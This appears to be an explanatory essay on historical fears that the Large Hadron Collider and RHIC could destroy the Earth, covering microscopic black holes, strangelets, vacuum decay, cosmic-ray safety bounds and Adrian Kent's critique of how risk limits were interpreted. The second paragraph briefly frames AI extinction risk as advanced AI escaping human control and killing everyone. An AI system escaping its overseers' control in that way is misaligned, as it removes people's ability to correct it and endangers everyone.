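# Fears that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, and what they show about claims of AI extinction

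## What people feared the collider would do

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre circular tunnel under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, built it to smash subatomic particles together and study what comes out. In the years before it first ran in September 2008, some people feared that a collision would create an object, most famously a black hole, that would destroy the Earth. Physicists published safety reviews in response, opponents went to court and lost, and CERN started the machine. It has since run, with breaks, for nearly eighteen years without destroying the Earth.

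People now bring up the episode in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans, usually because it escapes human control or someone misuses it. Many of the warnings concern superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and some of the people giving them want nobody to build it until the public consents. Skeptics can reply that people made similar claims about the LHC. Neither catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can settle either dispute by counting past cases. Both disputes raise the question of who should judge warnings of an unprecedented catastrophe from people inside or outside the field, and by what standard.

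### The machine and its energy

Two beams of particles travel around the LHC in opposite directions at close to the speed of light. Magnets steer them into each other at four points, where detectors record the debris. For most of the year the beams consist of protons, the nuclei of hydrogen atoms. For about a month CERN usually switches to heavy nuclei such as lead, which each contain about two hundred protons and neutrons. The black hole fear arose mainly over proton collisions, and the strangelet fear over collisions of heavy nuclei.

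The LHC's last collisions before its upgrade took place on 14 June 2026. By then, according to CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons*, it had delivered 54 million billion proton collisions to each of its two general-purpose detectors, and about 300 billion heavy-nucleus collisions to all the experiments combined. CERN switched it off two weeks later and plans to restart it in 2030.

Physicists measure the energy of such collisions in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when a potential difference of one volt accelerates it. A teraelectronvolt (TeV) is a trillion electronvolts, which is still a small amount of energy. CERN's *LHC Glossary* equates it with the energy of motion of a flying mosquito. LHC protons collided at 7 TeV in 2010 and at 13.6 TeV from 2022. On its page *The Large Hadron Collider*, CERN compares the higher energy to that of a needle falling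 a few centimetres.

The LHC is unusual because it concentrates that energy in such a small space. The physicists Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek used a baseball to explain this point in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, their safety review of an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York. If total energy were the measure of danger, they wrote, hitting a fastball would be far riskier than any accelerator experiment. A fast pitch carries about a hundred joules, tens of millions of times the energy of an LHC proton collision. But the ball shares that energy among so many protons and neutrons that each one gets less than a hundred-thousandth of an electronvolt, while each proton in the LHC carries nearly seven trillion electronvolts.

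When two lead nuclei collide, a colliding pair of nucleons (protons or neutrons) has 5.36 TeV between them, well under the 13.6 TeV of two single protons. But collisions of heavy nuclei involve a larger volume, in which hundreds of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, collide together in one hot, dense patch.

### Microscopic black holes

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can leave. The ones astronomers observe are heavier than the Sun. According to Einstein's general relativity, the LHC could not make even a tiny one, because the gravitational pull between two particles is far too weak.

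The idea that the LHC could make black holes came from theories in which space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. In some of these theories, gravity becomes much stronger over very short distances. Two particles colliding at LHC energies might then come close enough for gravity to turn them into a black hole far smaller than an atom. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that in 2001 two separate teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, could make such black holes under certain assumptions. The first step in the feared disaster therefore came from mainstream physics, and some physicists hoped to see it happen.

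Even if the collider made a microscopic black hole, three more things would have to happen before it could destroy the Earth. First, the hole would have to survive, but theory predicts that it would vanish before it reached the wall of the detector. Second, it would have to move slower than about 11 kilometres per second, or it would escape the Earth's gravity. Third, once it had settled inside the planet, it would have to absorb matter quickly. If it needed many billions of years to grow to a noticeable size, the Sun would die before the hole could harm anyone.

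The expectation that such a hole would vanish rests largely on Hawking radiation, an effect that the British physicist Stephen Hawking worked out in the 1970s. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's safety review by the five-member LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), gives the usual short explanation. Quantum mechanics requires pairs of particles and antiparticles to appear near the edge of a black hole. Sometimes one member of a pair falls in and the other escapes. To a distant observer, the hole is giving off radiation. The energy for it comes from the hole's own mass, so the hole shrinks. Smaller holes are hotter and radiate faster, so the process speeds up until nothing remains.

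As of the end of 2026, nobody has directly observed Hawking radiation. Ellis and colleagues reported the same in 2008, while noting a broad consensus among physicists that the effect is real. A black hole's temperature falls as its mass rises. One with the Sun's mass would be no more than about a millionth of a degree above absolute zero, going by the rough figure in *Hawking for everyone* (2024), and even the lightest black holes that astronomers have good evidence for are a few times as heavy, and so colder. Empty space, at nearly three degrees above absolute zero, is far warmer and drowns out any such glow. Direct confirmation may stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, according to *On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025).

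Physicists have looked for ways to study Hawking radiation without a black hole. In 1972 the Canadian theorist William Unruh imagined a fish that screams as it goes over a waterfall. Once the water falls faster than sound travels through it, the scream cannot travel back upstream, just as light cannot escape a black hole. Almost a decade later Unruh showed that the same equations describe both, and that the waterfall should give off its own version of Hawking radiation. Experimenters have since built such stand-ins in the laboratory. *Smaller than the tiniest scale in nature* (Feldman, 2026) describes a recent one made of light. These experiments support the mathematics, but none of them contains a black hole.

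A detector in the Mediterranean may have caught a more direct hint, a neutrino (a nearly massless particle) with extraordinary energy. *Una partícula golpeó la Tierra con 100.000 veces la energía del acelerador* (Farrés, December 2026) reports that a group of American physicists suggest it came from a small black hole, left over from the early universe, in the last stage of evaporating, which would make it a trace of Hawking radiation. So far this is a hypothesis about a single particle.

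The quickest answer to the black hole fear thus depended on an effect that nobody had measured. CERN's reviewers knew this and also worked out what would happen if a microscopic black hole did not evaporate.

### Strangelets

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, and particles that contain it typically decay within about a nanosecond. But theorists have speculated that matter with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of this hypothetical matter is called a strangelet.

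Even if strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, ordinary nuclei would not turn into it on their own. The first few strange quarks would make a nucleus heavier and less stable, so a great many quarks would have to change almost at once, which in practice never happens. People feared that an existing strangelet would make this sudden change unnecessary. An ordinary nucleus that touched the strangelet would merge with it and turn into strange matter. The larger strangelet would then convert the next nucleus, and so on until the whole planet had become a small, extremely dense ball.

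Jaffe and colleagues set out four conditions that would all have to hold before a collider could start this:

1. Strange matter in bulk is stable by itself, without the crushing pressure found inside a neutron star.
2. Very small lumps of it are at least long-lived, since a collision could produce only very small ones.
3. A collision between heavy nuclei can actually produce such a lump.
4. The lump's stable form has a negative electric charge.

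The last condition, a negative charge, matters because atomic nuclei are positively charged. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and gather a cloud of electrons, much as an ordinary nucleus does, while a negative one would pull nuclei in. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of the four conditions was unlikely to hold, and knew of no plausible reason to expect the third or the fourth. They could not offer a proof, because the theory of the forces between quarks is too hard to solve for a lump of this kind. Nine years later, Ellis and colleagues still acknowledged that no rigorous proof ruled out a negative charge.

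### Vacuum decay

The third fear concerns empty space. Physicists think of empty space, or the vacuum, as a medium with a structure that might exist in more than one state, roughly as water can be liquid or ice. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a knock makes it freeze all at once. Some physicists have speculated that our vacuum is in a similar condition, stable enough to have lasted since the early universe but not in the lowest-energy state available to it.

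Vacuum decay is the change to that lower state. A violent enough collision would create a small bubble of the new vacuum, which would expand at close to the speed of light. Matter as we know it could not exist inside. This scenario has the fewest steps of the four, requiring only that the vacuum be unstable in this way and that a collision be violent enough to start a bubble that grows. The destruction would spread beyond the Earth through the solar system and potentially the entire universe, with almost no warning because almost nothing could outrun it.

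### Magnetic monopoles

Every known magnet has a north pole and a south pole, and cutting one in half produces two smaller magnets, each with both poles. A magnetic monopole would be a particle with only one pole. Physicists have searched for monopoles for decades without finding any. In some theories that try to unify the forces of nature, a monopole could also make protons and neutrons break up into lighter particles. The monopole itself would be unchanged, so it could repeat the process with other protons and neutrons.

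The LHC could threaten the Earth with monopoles that destroy matter only if it could make them. The theories that predict such monopoles give them a mass equivalent to at least a trillion TeV, about seventy billion times the energy of an LHC collision. A much lighter kind, which those theories do not predict, would have to destroy matter fast enough to do damage before it left the planet. CERN's reviewers calculated in 2003 that a monopole would destroy about a microgram of matter on its way out.

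This fear never attracted much attention. CERN's public summary, *The safety of the LHC*, answers it alongside the others, but *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on how to assess very unlikely disasters, mentions only black holes, strange matter and vacuum decay.

### Why cosmic rays matter

Physicists answered all four fears with the same argument about cosmic rays, which are particles that reach the Earth from space. About 89% of them are protons, according to CERN's *Cosmic rays*, and the most energetic have far more energy than any particle an accelerator can produce. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars in enormous numbers for billions of years. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they should already have destroyed the Earth, and astronomers should see the effects elsewhere.

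The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because they hit stationary targets, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving forward at great speed. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, and a new particle can come out almost at rest. An electrically neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth and into space, while one made at the LHC might stay. A fast strangelet might break apart against ordinary nuclei before it could do any harm, but a slow one might survive.

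The difference in speed matters for black holes and strangelets but not for vacuum decay, since a growing bubble would be just as deadly whatever speed it started at. The physicists who reviewed RHIC in 1999 already had to deal with this difference for strangelets.

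## The Brookhaven scare and the first safety reviews, 1999 to 2003

Letters to a magazine led to the RHIC review. In March 1999 *Scientific American* published an article about the collider, which Brookhaven was about to start up. RHIC would smash gold nuclei together to briefly recreate the kind of matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. This alarmed several readers, and in July the magazine printed a letter from one of them, Walter Wagner, who later sued to stop the collider. Wagner described a miniature black hole that would sink towards the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within minutes. He calculated that RHIC's energy was too low to make one, but he allowed that his calculations might be wrong and asked whether anyone could be certain.

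Frank Wilczek, then a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, replied in the same issue. He dismissed the black hole because RHIC could not produce strong enough gravity. But he then raised a danger that Wagner had not asked about. He wrote that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, and that a reader might worry that one would convert everything around it. He thought this implausible too, since strangelets, if they existed, would start out very small and would not be "aggressive". In his history *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, the nuclear theorist Kapusta (2008) doubts that these words comforted anyone who was already worried.

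Physicists had already considered a similar question in private in January 1978, when a committee met in Berkeley, California, to discuss whether an accelerator there, the Bevalac, might create a super-dense form of nuclear matter that would grow by absorbing the matter around it. After a day and a half the members agreed unanimously that it would not, partly because cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without any such effect. They recorded this in a one-page report, but the laboratory's staff could not find a copy when Kapusta later asked for one.

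The 1999 discussion took place in the newspapers. On 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Held's *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), a post to a physics mailing list, reproduces a report from the New York paper *Newsday* that a reporter from an online news service then rang Brookhaven. The reporter asked, apparently in earnest, whether the collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane, which had crashed a few days earlier. The staff bulletin of Brookhaven National Laboratory (1999) reported that by August many employees had spent a weekend with family and friends who asked, half in jest, about the end of the world.

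Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, issued a statement the day after the *Sunday Times* story, saying that there was no chance of disaster and that he had asked experts to set out the arguments in a single report. A father of two wrote to the laboratory to ask why the director needed a report if there was no chance. Marburger told *Newsday* that he had decided on the review several weeks earlier, so the story did not prompt it, although the letters in *Scientific American* may have.

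### What the Brookhaven panel could rule out easily

Marburger's panel consisted of Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They saw no reason to delay the machine and posted their report in October 1999, before RHIC's first high-energy collisions.

They dealt with black holes in only a few lines. They used a number that reaches 1 when matter is squeezed tightly enough to become a black hole, and assumed, very generously, that all the energy of two gold nuclei ended up in the smallest space the collision could define. They got 10⁻²², or one part in ten thousand billion billion. This calculation used ordinary gravity. Two years later, theorists showed that extra dimensions might put black holes within the LHC's reach.

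The panel did not want to rely on theory alone to assess the risk of vacuum decay, so it turned to a 1983 calculation by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Hut and Rees had counted the natural collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which something travelling at the speed of light could have reached us by now. If any of those collisions had started a bubble of new vacuum, the bubble would already have destroyed us.

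Jaffe and colleagues updated the count to about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ (200 billion) collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. Since 10⁴⁷ natural collisions have passed without disaster, the chance of disaster in any one of them is unlikely to be much above 1 in 10⁴⁷. Multiplying that by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of disaster over the machine's whole life.

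Gold is about a hundred thousand times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so natural collisions between two gold nuclei are about ten billion times rarer than those between two iron nuclei. If we count only collisions between gold nuclei, the limit weakens to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still 1 in 50 trillion trillion.

The research group AI Impacts is skeptical of this argument in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, because of what some philosophers call the anthropic shadow. People can only live where the vacuum has not decayed, so they would see an undamaged region around them no matter how often decay happened elsewhere. This objection is much weaker against the strangelet arguments, which rest on the survival of the Moon and distant stars.

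### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

The panel spent most of its effort on strangelets, because one that met all four of the panel's conditions might be dangerous. The panel knew of nothing that would stop such a strangelet from absorbing matter from one nucleus after another. It would start out negative and become positive when it absorbed part of a nucleus, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could pull in the next nucleus.

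Physicists had several theoretical reasons to think that the reaction would never start. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to break the matter apart. A collision could make only small lumps, which should be less stable than large ones, as the smallest nuclei tend to be. The panel also expected RHIC to be less likely to make strangelets than earlier, lower-energy machines, where physicists had looked for them and found none.

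The panel then looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its iron-bearing surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there over five billion years, roughly 50 million billion times as many as RHIC would produce between gold nuclei. If RHIC were going to make even one dangerous strangelet, the collisions on the Moon should already have made an enormous number, yet the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

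However, most strangelets made on the Moon would be moving fast and would probably break up in the soil. The panel allowed for this by assuming that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC. They also had to decide which natural collisions resembled RHIC's, including whether iron could stand in for gold and whether collisions at lower energies counted.

The limit depends heavily on the answers. If iron can stand in for gold but only collisions at RHIC's energy count, the Moon has been through the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁶ RHIC collisions, after the allowance for break-up. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a limit of 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If lower energies also count, the limit falls to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The panel took this second figure very seriously because they thought lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets. But if a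 natural collision must involve both a nucleus as heavy as gold and RHIC's full energy, the Moon gives no useful limit.

### The supernova bound and "1 in 50 million"

Three physicists working at CERN had meanwhile identified a case in which the Moon argument would fail completely. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, supposed that collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair's centre of mass. At RHIC, such a strangelet would be nearly stationary and could settle in the surrounding material. Every strangelet that cosmic rays produced on the Moon would move at close to the speed of light and break up, so the Moon would survive however dangerous RHIC was. Both groups considered this case contrary to theory, but Dar and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold even if it occurred.

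They found that collisions like those at RHIC happen naturally in the space between the stars, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energy. In their argument below, *p* is the chance that a single collision makes a slow strangelet.

1. Slow strangelets from these collisions would come to rest in the thin gas between the stars and build up there. After ten billion years, each cubic centimetre would hold about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* of them.
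2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.
3. A strangelet inside a star would convert it to strange matter and release more energy than a supernova, the explosion of a dying star. Astronomers would notice.
4. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years. For strangelets to cause no more than half that number, *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹.

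Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ planned collisions, this gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of destroying the Earth. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause explosions, the extra starlight would still be detectable, and in the most pessimistic case that Dar and colleagues considered, the limit was 2 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times weaker.

The figure 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1 in 50 million, the number that Rees later made famous as the risk from such experiments. Dar and colleagues are very probably his source, though the matching figures alone cannot prove it. The number is one argument's upper limit on the risk, so quoting it as the chance of disaster is a misreading. Rees has continued to warn about colliders, and *This astronomer fears a physics experiment could swallow up the entire universe* (Powell, 2018) reported on a book in which he raised the subject again.

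Kapusta reports that the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote a book about catastrophic risks, cited Dar and colleagues for a different figure, an annual risk of less than 1 in 5 million. That matches the paper's weaker limit, for slow destruction, spread over ten years. The main limit works out at 1 in 500 million a year.

### Kent's arithmetic

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought that both groups had misinterpreted their numbers. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he played devil's advocate and looked for ways the limits could fail. A strangelet that lived for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years would have time to start growing at Brookhaven. In space it would decay long before it became part of a star, so the supernova argument would fail. The Moon argument would fail if only collisions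 of gold with gold made dangerous strangelets, no matter how fast the strangelets emerged. Kent did not claim that any of this was likely, but he pointed out that a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, which a physicist would normally ignore, matters a great deal when the subject is the end of the world.

In his second paper, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined how much reassurance the limits would offer even if they were correct. He multiplied each limit by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the number of expected deaths, which risk analysts use to compare a small chance of a large disaster with a larger chance of a small one. The main supernova limit allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 billion, or 120, expected deaths, and the weakest Moon limit allows 60,000. The table gives the figures for the other limits, including a tighter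 supernova limit that Jaffe and colleagues calculated by including iron and lower energies.

| Evidence, and which collisions count | Upper limit on the chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold on iron, lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
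| Moon: gold on iron, RHIC's energy | none | none |
| Supernovae: gold, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae: the same, with slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Supernovae: iron, lower energies | 10⁻²¹ | far below 1 |

Kent did not believe that RHIC would kill 120 people on average. A risk bound is an upper limit on a probability, and the true probability may be far lower. These bounds depend on how many similar collisions have happened in nature without disaster. If dangerous strangelets cannot exist, the true risk is zero, yet the supernova argument still gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸. If astronomers discovered that heavy cosmic rays collide ten times as often as they had thought, the bound would be ten times lower, but the danger from RHIC would be the same.

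Kent multiplied the bound by the population to test the claim that the bounds were reassuring by themselves, without any help from theory. Somebody who relies on a bound alone has no grounds for assuming that the true risk is lower, so he argued that the sensible test is whether they would go ahead if the risk were equal to the bound. He thought it clear that no government would have approved RHIC if a radiation leak were certain to kill 120 members of the public. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone also averages 120 deaths, and it is no better on the usual principle that people should be at least as averse to a gamble as to its average result.

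The same reasoning exposed a mistake in how both groups had described their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. RHIC would make 10¹⁹ collisions in that time, so if the chance per collision were at the limit of 10⁻¹⁹, it would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet, and the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed.

The first version of the Brookhaven review had a similar problem. It gave the supernova limit as a hundred million times below the level "required for the safety of RHIC". But at that level, RHIC would still make one dangerous strangelet on average. Elsewhere the panel described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guessed that the panel's four physicists had reasoned from the Moon's survival. If RHIC were sure to make a dangerous strangelet, at least ten thousand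 should already have formed on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. That does rule out near-certain disaster. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, an average of one would have formed on the Moon, with about a 37% chance of none. The Moon's survival therefore cannot exclude a risk of that size.

### How small would be small enough

Kent wanted people with no stake in the experiment to settle the acceptable risk in advance, and he looked for a standard that a public body already used. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, which advised on radiation safety, wanted those responsible for nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. Few people are highly exposed to such a site, and Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five. A one in a million chance of killing five people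 is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For an accident that would kill all six billion people on Earth, the same number of expected deaths corresponds to a probability of just under 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. An acceptable risk of killing everyone would therefore have to be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

This leaves out everyone who would have been born later. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a hundred years, about 10¹⁷ people would live in the billion years before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Counting them would bring the acceptable risk down to 10⁻²² a year. Kent acknowledged that this step was more controversial.

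Most of the limits in the table fall far short of the first standard. The last one, 10⁻²² a year, passes it easily, but only if the panel was right about which collisions resemble RHIC's and if strangelets live long enough to end up in stars. Kent's demand could therefore be met only with evidence that relied on the panel's physics.

Some of the people Kent talked to found his standard too strict. Some objected that he had counted the risk but ignored the benefits of the research. He partly accepted this, agreeing that the benefits might justify a looser limit than 10⁻¹⁵. But a laboratory that makes that argument has to tell the public that the risk is worth taking, and Brookhaven had told them that it was negligible. People at Brookhaven and CERN had also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to end humanity than an asteroid is. Kent put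 the asteroid risk between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ a year, which is close to the main supernova limit. He replied that a natural danger does not entitle anyone to add an avoidable one, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that many more die of other causes.

Kent knew of one earlier scientist who had reportedly named an acceptable risk of global catastrophe. During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether an explosion might set off a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had run one of the project's main laboratories. She wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth were more than about three in a million. According to her, the calculation gave slightly less, and the work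 went on. AI Impacts notes that three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths at the population of the time.

The number almost certainly did not come from a calculation. The physicists' technical report explained why such a chain reaction could not be expected, but it contained no probability and no basis for deriving one. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, said in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and that probabilities were not involved. When Kent asked him about the figure in 2000, Bethe answered through a colleague that Compton must have made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

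Compton lived for three years after the interview appeared and, as far as Kent could find, never corrected it. Kent inferred that Compton probably did say it, and that he regarded three in a million as about the most anyone should accept, even in a war against Nazi Germany. If so, the episode is better evidence of the risk Compton would tolerate than of the bomb test's danger. It also differs from the RHIC case, because Compton's number was supposedly an estimate of the risk itself.

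### What the reviewers withdrew and what they kept

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues revised their report. They removed the phrases about comfortable margins and said they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They also conceded that, if every worst-case assumption is allowed, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the chance of making a dangerous strangelet at RHIC. They thus gave up the claim that the evidence from nature was enough by itself, in the exact sense Kent had been testing.

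The panel kept its conclusion. The first version had already said that theory alone was enough to rule out a disaster, and the revised one relied on that argument more. The panel pointed out that finding a way around a bound does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. To escape all the limits, a critic had to combine assumptions that in the panel's view would "bend, if not break, the laws of physics", and anyone willing to do that could reject any evidence about any experiment.

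This is a good reply to the suggestion that RHIC was dangerous, but Kent had not suggested that. He called the revision an adequate scientific response and left open whether the theoretical arguments were sufficient. Later work supported the panel. The Danish physicist Jes Madsen found that light strangelets would be extremely unstable, that medium-sized ones would be positively charged, and that a collision could hardly form heavy ones. Wong reported in *Scientific American*'s follow-up, *The Safety of Strangelets*, that this should remove any remaining doubt.

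Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. If he meant that the product does not forecast deaths, he was right, but Kent had stressed the same point. De Rújula and his colleagues had presented their bound as enough to show that the collider was safe, and calculating expected deaths is a fair way to test that claim.

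Kent's remaining complaint was about how the decision had been made. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again or to tell the press that the argument had changed. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version. By then RHIC had been running for nearly three years, and its data later helped CERN's reviewers assess how likely the LHC was to make strangelets.

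The supernova argument was much weaker for the LHC because its lead nuclei would collide at about thirty times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays that energetic are far rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated in 1999 that their safety margin would shrink by a factor of about 53,000, which would put the upper limit on the risk from ten years of running near 1 in 1,000. They advised finding better limits before the machine started, or relying more on theory.

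## How CERN's reviewers argued that the collider was safe, 2003 to 2009

CERN published its first safety review of the LHC in 2003. The six physicists who wrote it, the LHC Safety Study Group, included Jes Madsen, whose work on strangelets had supported the Brookhaven panel. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Their case on black holes relied mainly on theory, which predicted that any the LHC produced would evaporate almost at once.

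Five years later, with the LHC nearly ready to start, CERN's management asked for a second review. By then physicists could draw on eight years of RHIC's operation and a good deal of theoretical work on how a collider might make black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts that physicists had assured the public in 1999 that no collider could make black holes for the foreseeable future, and that the papers of 2001 had contradicted that assurance.

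The LSAG, which succeeded the 2003 group, described that group as a panel of independent experts. Four of the LSAG's five members worked in CERN's own theory division: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann. The fifth, Igor Tkachev, was at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. The LSAG based its conclusions about black holes on a much longer technical paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Giddings had belonged to one of the two teams that first showed how the LHC might make black holes.

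### Counting nature's collisions

The LSAG began by counting how often cosmic rays had already produced collisions like those planned for the LHC. A cosmic ray needs far more energy than an LHC proton to produce an equally violent collision, because it hits a proton that is standing still and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Two LHC protons meet head-on, so all their energy can go into making new particles. In a cosmic-ray collision, the energy available for new particles rises only with the square root of the cosmic ray's energy. To match the LHC's design collision energy of 14 TeV, a cosmic-ray proton needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, or 100,000 TeV. Detectors have recorded cosmic rays with about a thousand times that energy.

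The count for the Earth goes like this:

1. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. That is one per square kilometre roughly every half hour.
2. The Earth's surface measures about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so about 250,000 of them hit the planet every second.
3. Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² hits.
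4. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was due to see about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its planned life. Nature has therefore carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth alone.

The Sun's surface area is 10,000 times the Earth's, so the figure for the Sun is about a billion programmes. Our galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars, and the visible universe has about 10¹¹ such galaxies. Ellis and colleagues estimated that the equivalent of about 10³¹ LHC programmes has already taken place across the universe, and that another 3 × 10¹³ take place every second.

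These figures are based on the assumption that the cosmic rays are protons. If they were all iron nuclei, the energy of each would be divided among 56 protons and neutrons, and the totals would fall by a factor of about 56. Cosmic rays would still have produced as many collisions on the Earth as about 2,000 LHC programmes.

Speed makes no difference to vacuum decay, so the safety argument there depends almost entirely on the number of collisions, though the anthropic shadow weakens it as it did the Brookhaven panel's argument. The number of past collisions is also evidence that magnetic monopoles are safe. A monopole moving through matter loses energy about a hundred times as fast as an ordinary charged particle, so the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made. Since the Earth is still here, such monopoles either do not exist or do no harm.

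### Why the count was not enough for black holes

The count of cosmic-ray collisions could not settle the black hole question alone, because black holes made by cosmic rays would move faster than those made at the LHC. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could affect matter only through gravity, and it might hit about one particle as it passed through the Earth. Most black holes made at the LHC would escape too, since the momenta of the two colliding particles rarely cancel exactly. But a few might be slow enough to stay, and the Earth's survival under cosmic rays is not evidence that those few would be harmless.

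Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, set out to close this gap. A dangerous black hole would have to be stable, and they gave two reasons to doubt that one could be. The first was Hawking radiation. They conceded that Hawking's original derivation relied on apparently invalid assumptions, but several later derivations reach the same result without them. The second reason, which does not depend on Hawking radiation, is that in quantum mechanics a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. Ordinary particles can carry away every conserved quantity that a black hole made from two quarks would have, so it should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

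A dangerous black hole would also have to be neutral. Quarks have electric charge, so most black holes made from them would start out charged. Matter slows charged objects through well-understood processes. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. If the LHC could make charged black holes, cosmic rays would already have left billions of them inside the Earth and the Sun, with no visible effect.

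A charged black hole could become neutral through the Schwinger mechanism, in which the strong electric field near the hole creates pairs of particles, and one member of each pair carries charge away. This mechanism relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so the feared black hole could exist only if Hawking radiation failed while the Schwinger mechanism still worked. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens, but they could not strictly exclude it, because the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the black hole's edge while Hawking radiation involves both sides of it. They therefore assumed the worst, a black hole that never evaporates and quickly loses its charge, and asked what it would do.

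### How fast a black hole could eat the Earth

At first the black hole is far smaller than an atomic nucleus, and it has to pull each nucleus away from the electric forces that hold it in place. It can do this only out to a certain distance, the capture radius *r*. As it moves at speed *v* through matter of density *ρ*, it sweeps out a narrow tube and swallows what is inside, so its mass *M* grows at the rate

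d*M*/d*t* = π*r*²*ρv*.

The black hole's capture radius grows with its mass. Once the radius exceeds the width of an atom, about one angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre), the black hole can draw in many atoms at a time, and the surrounding rock or metal flows towards it like a fluid.

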